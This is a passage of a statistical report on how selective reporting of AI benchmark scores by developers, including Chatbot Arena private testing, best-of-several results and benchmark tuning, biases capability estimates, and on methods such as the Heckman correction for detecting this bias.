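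The release of Llama 4 illustrates the problem. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one provider tested 27 private versions before making public one that ranked second. In a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its "experimental" Llama 4 Maverick was customised for human preference. Arena then added a separate entry for the version that anyone could download. Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed the wider claims that it had tuned special versions for the leaderboard and trained on test data.

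The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, while LMArena says its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly that companies may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier wording had not made this clear. That statement now appears in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*. In its first public reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release.

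Arena has since changed some of its rules but still allows private testing. In 2025 it planned to mark a score as provisional only if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, makes the score of every privately tested model preliminary until the model has "enough" new votes. Companies can still test several versions, see the results in private and withdraw a version before its test is complete. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later policy, has the same rules. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time, but neither policy includes these measures.

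Arena's rules are stricter for models that are already public. Once Arena starts testing one of these models, it completes the test and publishes the score, so publication does not depend on how well the model does.

### Accuracy of the scores that developers publish

Epoch AI compared published scores with its own runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology. For each of eight companies, it used the best model it had tested itself.

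| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement seems to be rare. But the test could only have detected large exaggerations. Epoch's standard errors range from 2 to 3.2 points, so a published score had to be about 4 to 6 points too high for the difference to be significant. Six of the seven developers' scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If Epoch's errors are independent, that average has a margin of error of about 2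 points, so it is compatible with anything from no inflation to a general inflation of up to 3 points.

Some gaps are larger. Anthropic reported 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55 per cent over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Stanford HAI also mentions documented cases in which models scored lower in independent tests than in their developers' reports. Different prompts or settings may account for some of these gaps, so a gap alone does not show that anyone meant to mislead.

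Confirming that published scores are accurate doesn't reveal anything about the scores a developer withheld. Suppose a company runs twenty benchmarks and publishes the twelve on which its model compares best with rivals. Epoch could repeat all twelve tests and confirm every figure without learning anything about the other eight. Repeating a test can reveal that a score was lucky, because it tends to fall the second time. But if the model has a lasting advantage on that benchmark, such as from training aimed at it, it will do well again and the repeat won't reveal the advantage.

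Developers are also unlikely to withhold GPQA Diamond scores, since it is the most popular benchmark among Western developers in the ranking by Baack and colleagues. Epoch's sample has one exception. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for Mistral Large, so Epoch used an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Mistral Large has the lowest score of the eight models, but it is also the oldest, and one case isn't enough to tell why Mistral left the score out.

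### Who supplies the scores in a public table

Benchmark tables usually combine developers' scores with those of other evaluators. To fill the BenchPress table, Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with a few recent models and collected the scores in their release posts, system cards, technical reports and model cards. These documents usually include scores for competing models, so the researchers added those models to the list and looked them up too. They then filled some of the remaining gaps from six leaderboards, including those of Epoch AI and Arena.

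They give two figures for the origin of the scores that are hard to square at first. About four in five come from the model provider's own materials, yet roughly half come from a source outside the model's own provider. The likely explanation is that developers publish scores for their rivals. When Google lists a score for an OpenAI model in a release post, the source is a provider's document, but not the document of the company that built the model. On this reading, the table divides roughly as follows:

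| Source of the score | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| The company that built the model | 50% |
| A competing developer | 30% |
| A leaderboard or other third party | 20% |

Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not give this breakdown, and the wording of their first figure does not quite fit it. The two figures may also refer to different stages of the data, since one covers the collected scores and the other the filtered table.

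If the breakdown is roughly right, the blanks in a model's row depend on its competitors as well as its own developer. A company that wants to look good would choose comparisons in which its own model did unusually well or a rival did unusually badly. It may also have tested the rival's model less carefully than its own. Such selection would make the rival look weaker than it is, whereas a developer's choices about its own scores would usually make its model look stronger. Nobody seems to have measured how much these effects cancel.

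The data card for the table, Microsoft's *benchpress score matrix*, shows that at least 15 benchmarks in the wider pool come from a single document, ByteDance's model card for Seed 2.0. None of them had enough scores to enter the final table. The pool also contains tests that companies label as internal, including OpenAI's tests of investment-banking and software work. Most of these dropped out too, but an internal OpenAI test of instruction following stayed in, which means that at least eight models have a score on it. Presumably most or all of those models are OpenAI's own.

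### Likely causes of blank cells

The panel estimators can handle missing scores whose absence depends only on capability and benchmark weights, but not those whose absence depends on the error term. Sorting the known causes into these two groups takes some judgement, because no developer publishes a list of its reasons for omitting scores.

| Cause of the blank | What it mainly depends on | Evidence that it leaves cells blank |
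|---|---|---|
| Benchmark newer than the model | Capability and benchmark, through their dates | Strong |
| Saturated benchmark | Capability and benchmark | Fairly strong |
| Cost of the test | Benchmark | Weak |
| Model cannot take the test | Capability and benchmark | Strong |
| In-house benchmark | Developer and benchmark, possibly the error | Strong, but weak for a link to the error |
| Unflattering result | Error, or capability for a model that is weak overall | Direct for private versions on Arena, weak for other benchmarks |

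Many scores must be missing simply because the model came out before the benchmark, since about 60 per cent of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found date from 2024 or 2025. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also find that developers often report scores for newer and older models on different benchmarks.

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to last for years now reach this point within months. The popularity ranks that Baack and colleagues calculated suggest that developers respond by dropping such tests. Here 1 is the most popular benchmark in each group, MMLU is an older test of general knowledge, MATH is a set of competition problems, and Humanity's Last Exam is a newer and much harder test:

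| Benchmark | Closed models | Open-weight models | Fully open-source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35 | 6 | 1 |
| MATH | 24 | 11 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 | 7 | not ranked |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6 | 10 | not ranked |

Many open models are small, and their scores on older tests can still differ noticeably, while the strongest closed models would score near the top. If developers omit scores for this reason, whether a score is missing depends on the model's capability and the test's difficulty. But developers of open models may also keep reporting older tests so that researchers can compare new models with earlier ones.

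Cost could plausibly explain some missing scores, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, whereas one run of Vending-Bench 2, a business simulation covering a year, takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the official score averages five runs. These costs probably matter more to independent evaluators and small laboratories than to a company that spends far more on training. If someone skips a test because of its price before seeing any result, the missing score should be unrelated to whether the model would have been lucky on that test.

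MMMU, a test that combines images and text, ranks second among Western developers but thirtieth among Chinese ones. This may be partly because text-only models have no scores on image tests. Baack and colleagues do not test this explanation, and Chinese developers may instead prefer other image benchmarks.

In-house benchmarks are common and becoming more so. Baack and colleagues count 36 that a developer created at least in part and then used on its own models. OpenAI alone highlighted 10 of its own, and more than half of the 36 date from 2025. A company may build a test because public benchmarks don't cover a new product or the work its customers do, or because a private test is less likely to leak into training data. But developers tend to measure what they have worked on, so their own models may do better on these tests than their general capability predicts. Rivals' scores would then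 be missing where the developer's model has an advantage. Testing for this would require scores for several companies' models on the same in-house benchmark, and these rarely exist for internal tests.

Concerns about a benchmark's quality don't seem to have much influence on whether developers drop it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published studies contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60 per cent of the mentions of the exam that Baack and colleagues found came after that report.

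The evidence that developers withhold unflattering results is strongest for Arena, where researchers saw the private models and the rules let companies keep those models' ratings private. But Singh and colleagues never saw the final ratings of other companies' private models, so they could not check whether the released version had the highest rating. For ordinary benchmarks, outsiders have no record of private runs. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that major developers report with benchmarks they don't, and found a small difference that could easily have been chance.

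Developers can also select on the error without meaning to hide anything. They run the same benchmarks repeatedly to compare versions of a model and choose one for release. The chosen version will tend to have been a little lucky on those benchmarks, or to suit them unusually well. An engineer who sees a surprisingly low score may look for a fault in the testing software, find one and rightly repeat the run. If nobody checks surprisingly high scores with the same care, the errors in the published scores will average above zero even though every correction was justified.

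## How selective reporting distorts estimated capability

If the errors in published scores average above zero, the excess biases the estimates. It can raise a model's estimated capability, make a benchmark look easier than it is, or create an extra factor, depending on who withholds scores and how strictly.

### The bias in one model's estimate

Suppose an analyst fits one capability and already knows the benchmark weights. The earlier formula for the least-squares estimate then gives an average error of

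E[λ̂_i − λ_i] = Σ f_t E[e_it | reported] / Σ f_t²

where both sums run over the benchmarks that model i's developer reported. If scores are missing conditionally at random, every expectation on the right is zero. If the developer favours scores with high errors, the expectations are positive and the estimated capability is too high. Su and colleagues note that this case needs a separate correction.

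Suppose the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, and the developer publishes a score only if its error is positive. The average published error is then σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. With σ = 5 points, published scores are on average 4 points too high. If n published benchmarks all have weight f, the bias in capability is

n · f · 0.8σ / (n · f²) = 0.8σ/f

Publishing more scores under the same rule reduces random variation in the estimate but not the bias, because the number of benchmarks cancels out of the bias. Positive errors have a standard deviation of about 0.6σ, so the estimate of the model's expected score has a standard error of 1.5 points with four published scores and 0.75 points with sixteen. The bias is 4 points in both cases.

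A less strict developer might withhold only the worst results:

| Share of scores withheld, lowest errors first | Average published error | With σ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19σ | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0.42σ | 2.1 |
| 50% | 0.80σ | 4.0 |
| 75% | 1.27σ | 6.4 |

The company in the earlier example, which runs twenty benchmarks and publishes twelve, falls between the second and third rows. If it chose the twelve with the highest errors, those errors would average 0.62σ, or 3.1 points.

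Developers' decisions about which scores to publish also depend on cost, habit and what customers ask about, which weakens the link between a score's error and whether it is published. Suppose a developer publishes half of its scores, and its inclination to publish is normally distributed and has a correlation of ρ with the error. The average published error is then about 0.8ρσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 5 points, it is 2 points.

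An excess of 4 percentage points on a WeirdML score near 50% corresponds to about 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. The same excess on ARC-AGI corresponds to about 0.8 points because its curve is steeper.

### A ranking that changes

On the earlier benchmarks with weights 10, 20 and 30, a model of capability 2 has expected scores of 20, 40 and 60, but suppose it scores 24, 34 and 66. A rival of capability 2.1 scores 21, 42 and 63, exactly as expected, and its developer publishes all three scores.

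| Published scores | Calculation | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| First model, all three | 2,900 / 1,400 | 2.07 |
| First model without the 34 | 2,220 / 1,000 | 2.22 |
| First model without the 24 | 2,660 / 1,300 | 2.05 |
| Rival, all three | 2,940 / 1,400 | 2.10 |

When all the scores are published, the rival correctly ranks first. If the first model's developer withholds the score of 34, that model moves ahead of the rival by 0.12.

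The third row shows the effect of leaving out the first benchmark for a reason unrelated to the error, such as its price. The estimate still falls, because the error on that benchmark happened to be positive. With other errors it could have risen or stayed the same. Over many models these changes would average out, but withholding low scores moves the estimates in one direction.

The fit also looks better after the developer withholds the 34. The squared error falls from 81 with all three scores to 3.6 with two, because 24 and 66 are both close to what a capability of 2.22 implies. An analyst who judged the estimates by how well they fit the published scores would prefer the wrong one. The analyst would also fill the blank with 2.22 × 20 = 44.4, more than 10 points above the withheld score.

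### Selection common to all developers

A bias that is the same for every model is much less harmful if the analyst estimates a level, or offset, for each benchmark:

y_it = a_t + λ_i f_t + e_it

If published scores on a benchmark are too high by an average of 4 points for every model, least squares raises a_t by 4 and leaves the estimated capabilities unchanged. The benchmark therefore looks easier than it is. In Ho and colleagues' curve, the difficulty D_b acts as an offset, so a shift that is equal on the stretched score scale would lower the estimated difficulty. BenchPress subtracts each benchmark's mean, which has a similar effect. Its predictions for blank cells would still be 4 points too high for an independent test, though about right for the scores developers publish.

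Without an offset, the shift changes the estimated capabilities by an amount that depends on which benchmarks a model has scores for. If the three weights are known and every published score is raised by 4 points, the estimate rises by 0.17 for a model with all three scores and by 0.4 for a model with a score only on benchmark 1.

Developers can also follow the same rule and get different shifts. Suppose they all withhold any score below 60 on some benchmark, and errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5 points:

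| Expected score | Chance of publication | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 98% | 70.3 |
| 60 | 50% | 64.0 |
| 50 | 2% | 61.9 |

Selective reporting barely raises the scores of the strongest of these models, but it raises those of the weakest by 12 points in the rare cases when they are reported. A true difference of 20 points between them shrinks to 8.4. A constant offset cannot correct this because the shift depends on capability. The benchmark appears to separate models less sharply than it does, so its estimated weight is too small.

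### Selection that differs between developers

Suppose ten developers each test one model on the same equally weighted benchmarks. Nine withhold enough low scores to raise their published averages by 4 points, with the blanks spread evenly, and the tenth publishes everything. The offsets absorb the average shift of 3.6 points, so relative to the average model, the nine look 0.4 points too strong and the tenth looks 3.6 points too weak. If only one developer had withheld scores, its model would have looked 3.6 points too strong and the others 0.4 points too weak. The underestimate for a developer that publishes everything therefore grows as withholding becomes more common.

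When benchmarks have different weights, a developer's strictness can also look like a special skill. Suppose one developer's published errors average 4 points on each of benchmarks 1, 2 and 3, which have weights 10, 20 and 30, while other developers' errors average zero. If the weights are known and there are no offsets, the developer's models gain 0.17 in estimated capability. That accounts for 1.7, 3.4 and 5.1 points on the three benchmarks, leaving differences of +2.3, +0.6 and −1.1. The models appear unusually good at what benchmark 1 measures and slightly weak at what benchmark 3 measures.

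This pattern has the same form as a factor, since it is the product of an indicator for the developer and a shift for each benchmark. If an analyst fits a second capability and the developer has enough models in the table, the second capability may simply separate that developer's models from the rest.

Epoch AI found a factor that separates models in this way, with Claude models at the top, but selective reporting by Anthropic probably doesn't explain it. The four benchmarks with large positive weights on the factor are The Agent Company, OSUniverse, OSWorld and the Factorio Learning Environment. Ho and colleagues searched for scores published by eight major developers and found them for only one of the four, OSWorld, so Claude's scores on the other three presumably came from outside evaluators. Epoch's explanation is that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding. The factor was only borderline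 significant, and Epoch had filled in missing scores using similar models, so its exact shape is uncertain.

Educational testing has a similar problem when examinees choose their questions. Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018), in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*, describe an earlier model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on θ + γ − b, where θ is the person's ability, γ is the advantage gained by choosing, and b is the question's difficulty. The analyst can estimate only the sum θ + γ from answers to chosen questions. Separating the two requires mandatory questions or an assumption about how ability and the advantage vary together.

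Scores reported by competitors can push a model's estimate down. In the rough breakdown of the BenchPress table given earlier, half of a model's scores come from its own developer and 30 per cent from competitors. If the developer's figures were 4 points too high, competitors' figures 4 points too low and the rest correct, the average would be 0.8 points too high. The average would be more inflated for a model that competitors rarely include in their comparisons.

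### Effects on models with complete scores

So far the benchmark weights have mostly been known. When the analyst has to estimate them, selective reporting by one group of developers can also change the capability estimates for other developers' models.

Suppose that three models have capabilities 1, 2 and 3, which the analyst knows from other benchmarks. Their developers publish scores on benchmark 3 only when the results are good, so the published errors average 4 points. Least squares then gives the benchmark an average weight of

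30 + 4 × (1 + 2 + 3)/(1² + 2² + 3²) = 31.7

A fourth model has capability 2 and scores exactly 20, 40 and 60 on the three benchmarks, and its developer publishes all its scores. Its estimated capability would be 2 with the correct weights, but it is 1.93 when benchmark 3 has a weight of 31.7. The error comes from that weight, not from the model's scores or its developer's reporting.

Selective reporting can also distort estimates for benchmarks on which nobody withholds a score, because the same capability number is fitted to all of a model's results. Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, studied the equivalent problem in exams. In their simulations, as Pena and colleagues describe them, 5,000 examinees answered 50 mandatory questions and chose one question from each of 75 additional pairs. When examinees could tell which questions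 they would get right, the estimated difficulties of the chosen questions were much too low. The estimates for the mandatory questions were also too low, but by less.

The second effect may have a different sign in a benchmark table, depending on how the analyst fixes the scale. If selective reporting has raised some models' estimated capabilities, their scores on a fully reported benchmark will look low relative to those estimates. That benchmark can then appear harder than it is, which makes other models look more capable.

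In another of these simulations, examinees' choices depended on their ability, and the standard exam model overestimated the difficulty of hard questions and underestimated the difficulty of easy ones. Interactive fixed effects should avoid this distortion because they assume no particular distribution of capability.

### The best of several results

A developer can also choose among several results for the same benchmark and publish the highest. This leaves no blank cell, so even a complete table can contain the bias. If the results have the same expected value and independent normal errors, the average excess of the highest is:

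| Number of results | Average excess of the highest | With σ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 10.0 |

The first few attempts have the largest effect. Going from one result to ten adds 1.54σ, while going from ten to 27 adds less than half that amount.

This calculation treats all the differences between results as luck, but if the results come from ten different versions of a model, part of the lead may be real. Suppose the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, and each measured rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ. The version with the highest measured rating exceeds the average by 1.54√(τ² + σ²), and the share of this due to luck is σ²/(τ² + σ²). With σ = 10 rating points:

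| Spread of true ratings (τ) | Measured lead of the best version | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 0 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 34.4 | 27.5 | 6.9 |

The more the versions differ in quality, the larger the lead but the smaller the bias, because the highest-rated version is more likely to really be better. This explains much of the disagreement over Chatbot Arena, since the simulation by Singh and colleagues reports the whole lead, while *Feedback on Figure 7* counts only the part due to luck as bias.

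The less precise the ratings are, the more a developer gains by chance from reporting only the best of several versions. Arena found a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 identical versions. The highest of 50 draws from the same normal distribution is expected to be 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so this gain implies that the ratings have a standard error (σ) of about 5 points. The two identical copies that Singh and colleagues submitted had margins of error of about 20 points, which implies a σ of about 10 and a gain of 22 points for the best of 50. Singh and colleagues also simulated a weaker family of models that overtook a stronger one because its developer could test several versions and the rival only one. If σ is 10 and the versions within a family don't really differ, testing ten versions would on average make up for a deficit of 15 points.

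Versions of the same model also tend to get the same questions right, so their errors are similar. A test that happens to suit one version will probably suit the others, so picking the best score inflates the result less. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation for five versions of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba. It was 0.90 across all the individual questions, but only 0.46 for the score they studied, which was the average of two benchmarks, MMLU (14,042 questions) and the mathematics test GSM8K (1,319 questions). The correlation was lower for the average because GSM8K accounts for 91 per cent of its random variation, and the versions were less alike on GSM8K. When Yang and Chen treated the subjects in MMLU as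 the random sample, instead of its individual questions, the correlation was 0.92.

For the best of 27 versions, the expected excess is about 1.5σ if the versions' scores have a correlation of 0.46, and about 0.6σ if the correlation is 0.92. The right correlation to use depends on what would change if one repeated the test. Yang and Chen calculate that a lead chosen from 27 related versions has to meet the same standard of evidence as one chosen from 5 to 19 independent versions, depending on which plausible correlation is used.

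Yang and Chen compared 394 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher rank had no statistical support, even before allowing for selection. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, so a slight bias could reverse the order of many of these pairs.

A developer can also choose the best of several test settings. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a computer can search and compare. These models receive a short instruction with each task. The researchers used language models to write about 40 plausible instructions for each of 11 tasks, then tested six embedding models with them. For most of the models, the published score was higher than the median score with these instructions. bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best instruction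 for each task and the other models kept their defaults.

Developers may have achieved the high published scores without searching for favourable instructions, since a model may work best with the wording its developer used in training. Some published scores were also unusually low, including those of the BGE models on three tasks. If users can easily find the best instruction themselves, a score obtained with it reflects performance they can get, but comparing models is still unfair if only one developer has looked for the best instruction.

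The bias is worse if a developer takes each benchmark's score from a different version of a model. Suppose one version scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and another scores 60 and 80. Publishing the higher score on each test gives an average of 80, although each version averages 70. Even real differences between versions create bias here, because no single version achieved both high scores. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks.

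### Tuning to a benchmark

Withholding low scores and choosing the best of several results change which errors the public sees. Tuning or training a model for a particular benchmark changes the errors themselves, so it biases the estimate even if the developer publishes every score.

Tuning for benchmarks and selective reporting can reinforce each other. Suppose tuning adds 6 points to a model's score on half of its benchmarks, and all benchmarks are weighted equally. Tuning then inflates the average score by 3 points if the developer publishes every result, and by 6 points if it publishes only the results on benchmarks it tuned for.

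Only the part of the gain that doesn't carry over to other tasks is an error. Training on programming problems can make a model better at programming in general, and a coding factor should include that improvement. *The Benchmark Trap* describes less useful gains on SWE-bench, where developers reportedly fit their methods so closely to the benchmark that the effect resembles memorisation. Most of the gain in the ArenaHard experiment by Singh and colleagues also seems specific to the test.

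Evidence suggests that tuning raises some models' scores on a benchmark more than others', so the benchmark's offset cannot fully absorb the effect. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) audited several models for signs of contamination and found suspicious gains of different sizes in many of them. Two models with similar scores could therefore differ considerably in capability.

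### Derived and measured effects

The sizes given for withheld scores follow from assumed errors and reporting rules. Measuring the effect would require the scores that developers did not publish. The evidence for the other mechanisms varies:

| Effect | Derived or simulated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld low scores raise a model's capability | Derived | No clear effect in the test by Ho and colleagues |
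| A developer's strictness appears as an extra factor | Derived | No |
| Selection changes the estimates for other models | Derived, and simulated for exam questions | No |
| The best of several results is too high | Derived and simulated | Partly, for instructions to embedding models |
| Tuning raises scores on one benchmark | The effect on capability is derived | Yes, for ArenaHard |

One could measure selection directly by asking people which questions they would prefer to answer and then having them answer all of them. Pena and colleagues describe a study in which 225 students did this with pairs of questions. In one pair, a fifth of the students preferred the much harder question, and they did far better on the one they had rejected. Developers who already know their scores can select on the error much more effectively than people who choose before seeing their results.

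The comparison by Ho and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test of selective reporting on AI scores. Their typical prediction error was about 10 percentage points, so published scores would be about 8 percentage points too high if developers withheld the lower half. On Epoch's current scale, that would raise a capability estimate by about 1.5 points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and by 4 points on one like WeirdML. The difference they found between reported and unreported benchmarks equals about 3 points on the same scale. Strict withholding could produce a difference that large, but so could tuning, and Ho and colleagues could not distinguish the difference from chance.

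## Detecting and correcting for selective reporting

Analysts usually check a method for filling in missing scores by hiding some published scores and predicting them from the rest. This check cannot reveal selective reporting, because the hidden scores went through the same selection as the scores used to predict them. Each statistical correction needs either a strong assumption or information that a table of published scores lacks. The surest way to get that information is to run the tests whose results nobody has published.

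### Held-out tests

Suppose again that errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5 points and that developers publish a score only if its error is positive, so published scores are 4 points too high on average. A method trained on these scores would learn to predict 4 points more than the true expected score. Its accuracy would depend on which scores it had to predict:

| Scores to predict | Average overprediction | Median absolute error |
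|---|---|---|
| Hidden published scores | 0 | 2.2 |
| Withheld scores | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| All scores | 4.0 | 4.5 |

A held-out test measures only the first row, where the method looks unbiased and accurate. If developers published everything, even predictions equal to the expected scores would have a median error of 3.4 points. Selective reporting therefore improves the test result, because it removes scores with negative errors and so makes the published scores vary less.

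Prediction intervals have the same weakness. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give each BenchPress prediction a 90 per cent interval, calibrated on hidden published scores. In this example, an interval of 4.2 points either side of the prediction would contain 90 per cent of the hidden published scores but only 4 per cent of the scores that developers withheld. Real developers are unlikely to be so strict about what they publish, but calibrating on published scores could not show whether they were.

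Held-out tests can even favour the worse of two methods. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Recommendations as Treatments* with film ratings, which people mostly give to films they like. They filled in a whole table of ratings, then revealed 5 per cent of it, with high ratings much more likely to appear. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and another did so to some four-star films. Over the whole table, the average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, so the second set was better. On the revealed ratings alone, they were 0.011 and 0.173, so the first set looked better.

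A more informative test would train a method on developers' own scores and then use it to predict the results of evaluators who publish everything they run. The two groups may use different settings, so an analyst would also need some cells that both have reported, and these are scarce. In the records behind *Evaluation Cards* (2026), 98.2 per cent of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs were reported by only one party, which leaves about 900 with a second source. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight include any third-party evaluation.

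### Patterns in the blanks

Analysts can check whether missing scores are related to variables they observe. Kearns found that 181 of the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard lacked complete results, and saw no relation between missing results and model size, publication date or overall performance. That is reassuring for this leaderboard, but its operators run the tests themselves, so the finding provides little evidence about which scores developers choose to publish.

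*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) reports a similar check of whether researchers give the computing cost of an AI method more often when the method performs well. In a sample of 1,122 cases, it found no significant association between whether a cost was reported and whether the AI method had outperformed the alternative (p = 0.814). This check was possible because each method's performance was known even when its cost was missing. It can't be applied in the same way to withheld benchmark scores, because the missing score is the very result that may have led researchers to withhold it.

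No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested directly whether the AI scores that developers withhold are lower than their published scores would predict. Ho and colleagues come close by comparing reported and unreported benchmarks, but they compare whole benchmarks and leave out the blank cells. Another attempt, *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026), uses a method that economists developed for incomplete wage data and similar problems.

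### The Heckman correction

The economist James Heckman proposed in 1979 to model the decision that makes an outcome visible together with the outcome itself. Su and colleagues outline a version for interactive fixed effects. The score follows the usual equation, y_it = x_it'β + λ_i'f_t + e_it, and a second equation describes reporting:

d_it = 1 if s_it + u_it > 0, where s_it = z_it'δ + h(α_i, g_t)

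Here z_it contains observed influences on reporting, and δ contains their effects. The function h combines unobserved traits of the model, α_i, with unobserved traits of the benchmark, g_t. The term u_it contains everything else that affects the decision, including whatever the developer knows about the error.

Su and colleagues assume that e_it and u_it are jointly normal. If u_it has variance 1, e_it has standard deviation σ, and the two have correlation ρ, then the average error of a reported score is

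E[e_it | reported] = ρσ · φ(s_it)/Φ(s_it)

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction φ/Φ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is large when publication was unlikely. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 5 points, it gives:

| Chance of publication | Inverse Mills ratio | Average published error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 4.4 |

If a score was published despite having only a 10 per cent chance of publication, something unusual must have favoured it. When ρ is positive, this was often an error that pushed the score upward.

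To make the correction, the analyst first fits the reporting equation to the indicators d_it, which are known for every cell, and calculates the ratio for each reported score. The analyst then adds the ratio to the main regression as another covariate. Its coefficient estimates ρσ, so an estimate near zero suggests that reporting does not depend on the error. Su and colleagues expect their convergence and bias results to carry over after allowing for the error in the estimated ratio, but they don't work this out formally.

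They also warn that joint normality may be too strong an assumption. We have little evidence on whether it holds for AI scores. Ho and colleagues ran four tests of whether the errors in their fit were normal. Three rejected normality and one did not (p about 0.81). These tests can't settle the matter because they use only the errors of published scores, which selection would make non-normal even if the errors of all scores, published and withheld, were normal.

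### Variables that affect only reporting

The correction is much more reliable with an instrument, a variable in z_it that affects whether a score appears but not the score itself. Suppose several equally capable models have an expected score of 90 on a benchmark. Half of their developers are short of staff and publish the score 50 per cent of the time, while the others publish it 90 per cent of the time. Using the numbers in the table above, the published scores average 92.0 in the first group and 90.5 in the second. Staff shortages do not change what the models can do, so the gap of 1.5 points must come from selection. The two groups' ratios differ by 0.60, which gives ρσ = 1.5/0.60 = 2.5. Subtracting 2.5 × 0.80 from 92.0 recovers the expected score of 90.

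Without an instrument, the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the ratio. Howe simulated the two-step method with and without an instrument, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9 with the selection decision. Where selection had removed most of the data, the method with an instrument had an average bias of 0.002, and its 90 per cent intervals contained 88.9 per cent of new outcomes. Without an instrument, the bias was 0.778 and the intervals contained 40.3 per cent. Howe generated the noise from a joint normal distribution, as the method assumes, so these results show how it performs when its assumptions hold.

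Howe also applied the method to real AI scores from Papers with Code, a website that collected results from machine-learning papers until 2025. For each task, Howe took the eight datasets with the most reported results. The equations for scores and for reporting both used a model's average result on other datasets and a separate level for each dataset, with no instrument. In eight of the 13 fits, the estimated ρ reached its limit of 1 or −1, a well-known sign that the data cannot determine it. The other five estimates differed even in sign. The estimate was 0.87 for two versions of the ImageNet image test, which would mean that researchers favour lucky scores, and −0.90 for machine translation, which would mean the opposite. Howe presents these fits as a warning about method and draws no conclusion about how researchers report.

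Instruments are harder to find for a score table because the analyst doesn't know which models are equally capable. A useful instrument has to affect reporting for particular models on particular benchmarks. If a staff shortage led a developer to publish less on every benchmark, the resulting rise in its published scores would look like higher capability. A variable that changed reporting on one benchmark for every model would make that benchmark look easier or harder than it is.

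Evaluation cost seems a natural candidate because it varies so much, but most of the variation is between benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) found that an average question from one reasoning task cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as an MMLU question about world religions. The cost of a run is roughly the amount of text the benchmark requires times the model's price per unit of text, so its logarithm is roughly a benchmark term plus a model term, and the function h can absorb both. The remaining variation comes from how much more text a particular model writes on a particular benchmark than expected. It could affect the score, since a model that reasons at greater length may also answer more questions correctly.

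Howe suggests two other candidates, dataset release dates and the page limits of academic venues. A developer has little time to run a benchmark released just before a model's launch, and the time available does vary from cell to cell. But the developer also has less time to tune the model to that benchmark, and the questions are less likely to have leaked into its training data, so the release date also affects the error. Page limits can force researchers to leave out results, but release posts and model cards have no such limits. None of these candidates is convincing for developers' scores.

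### Reweighting by the chance of publication

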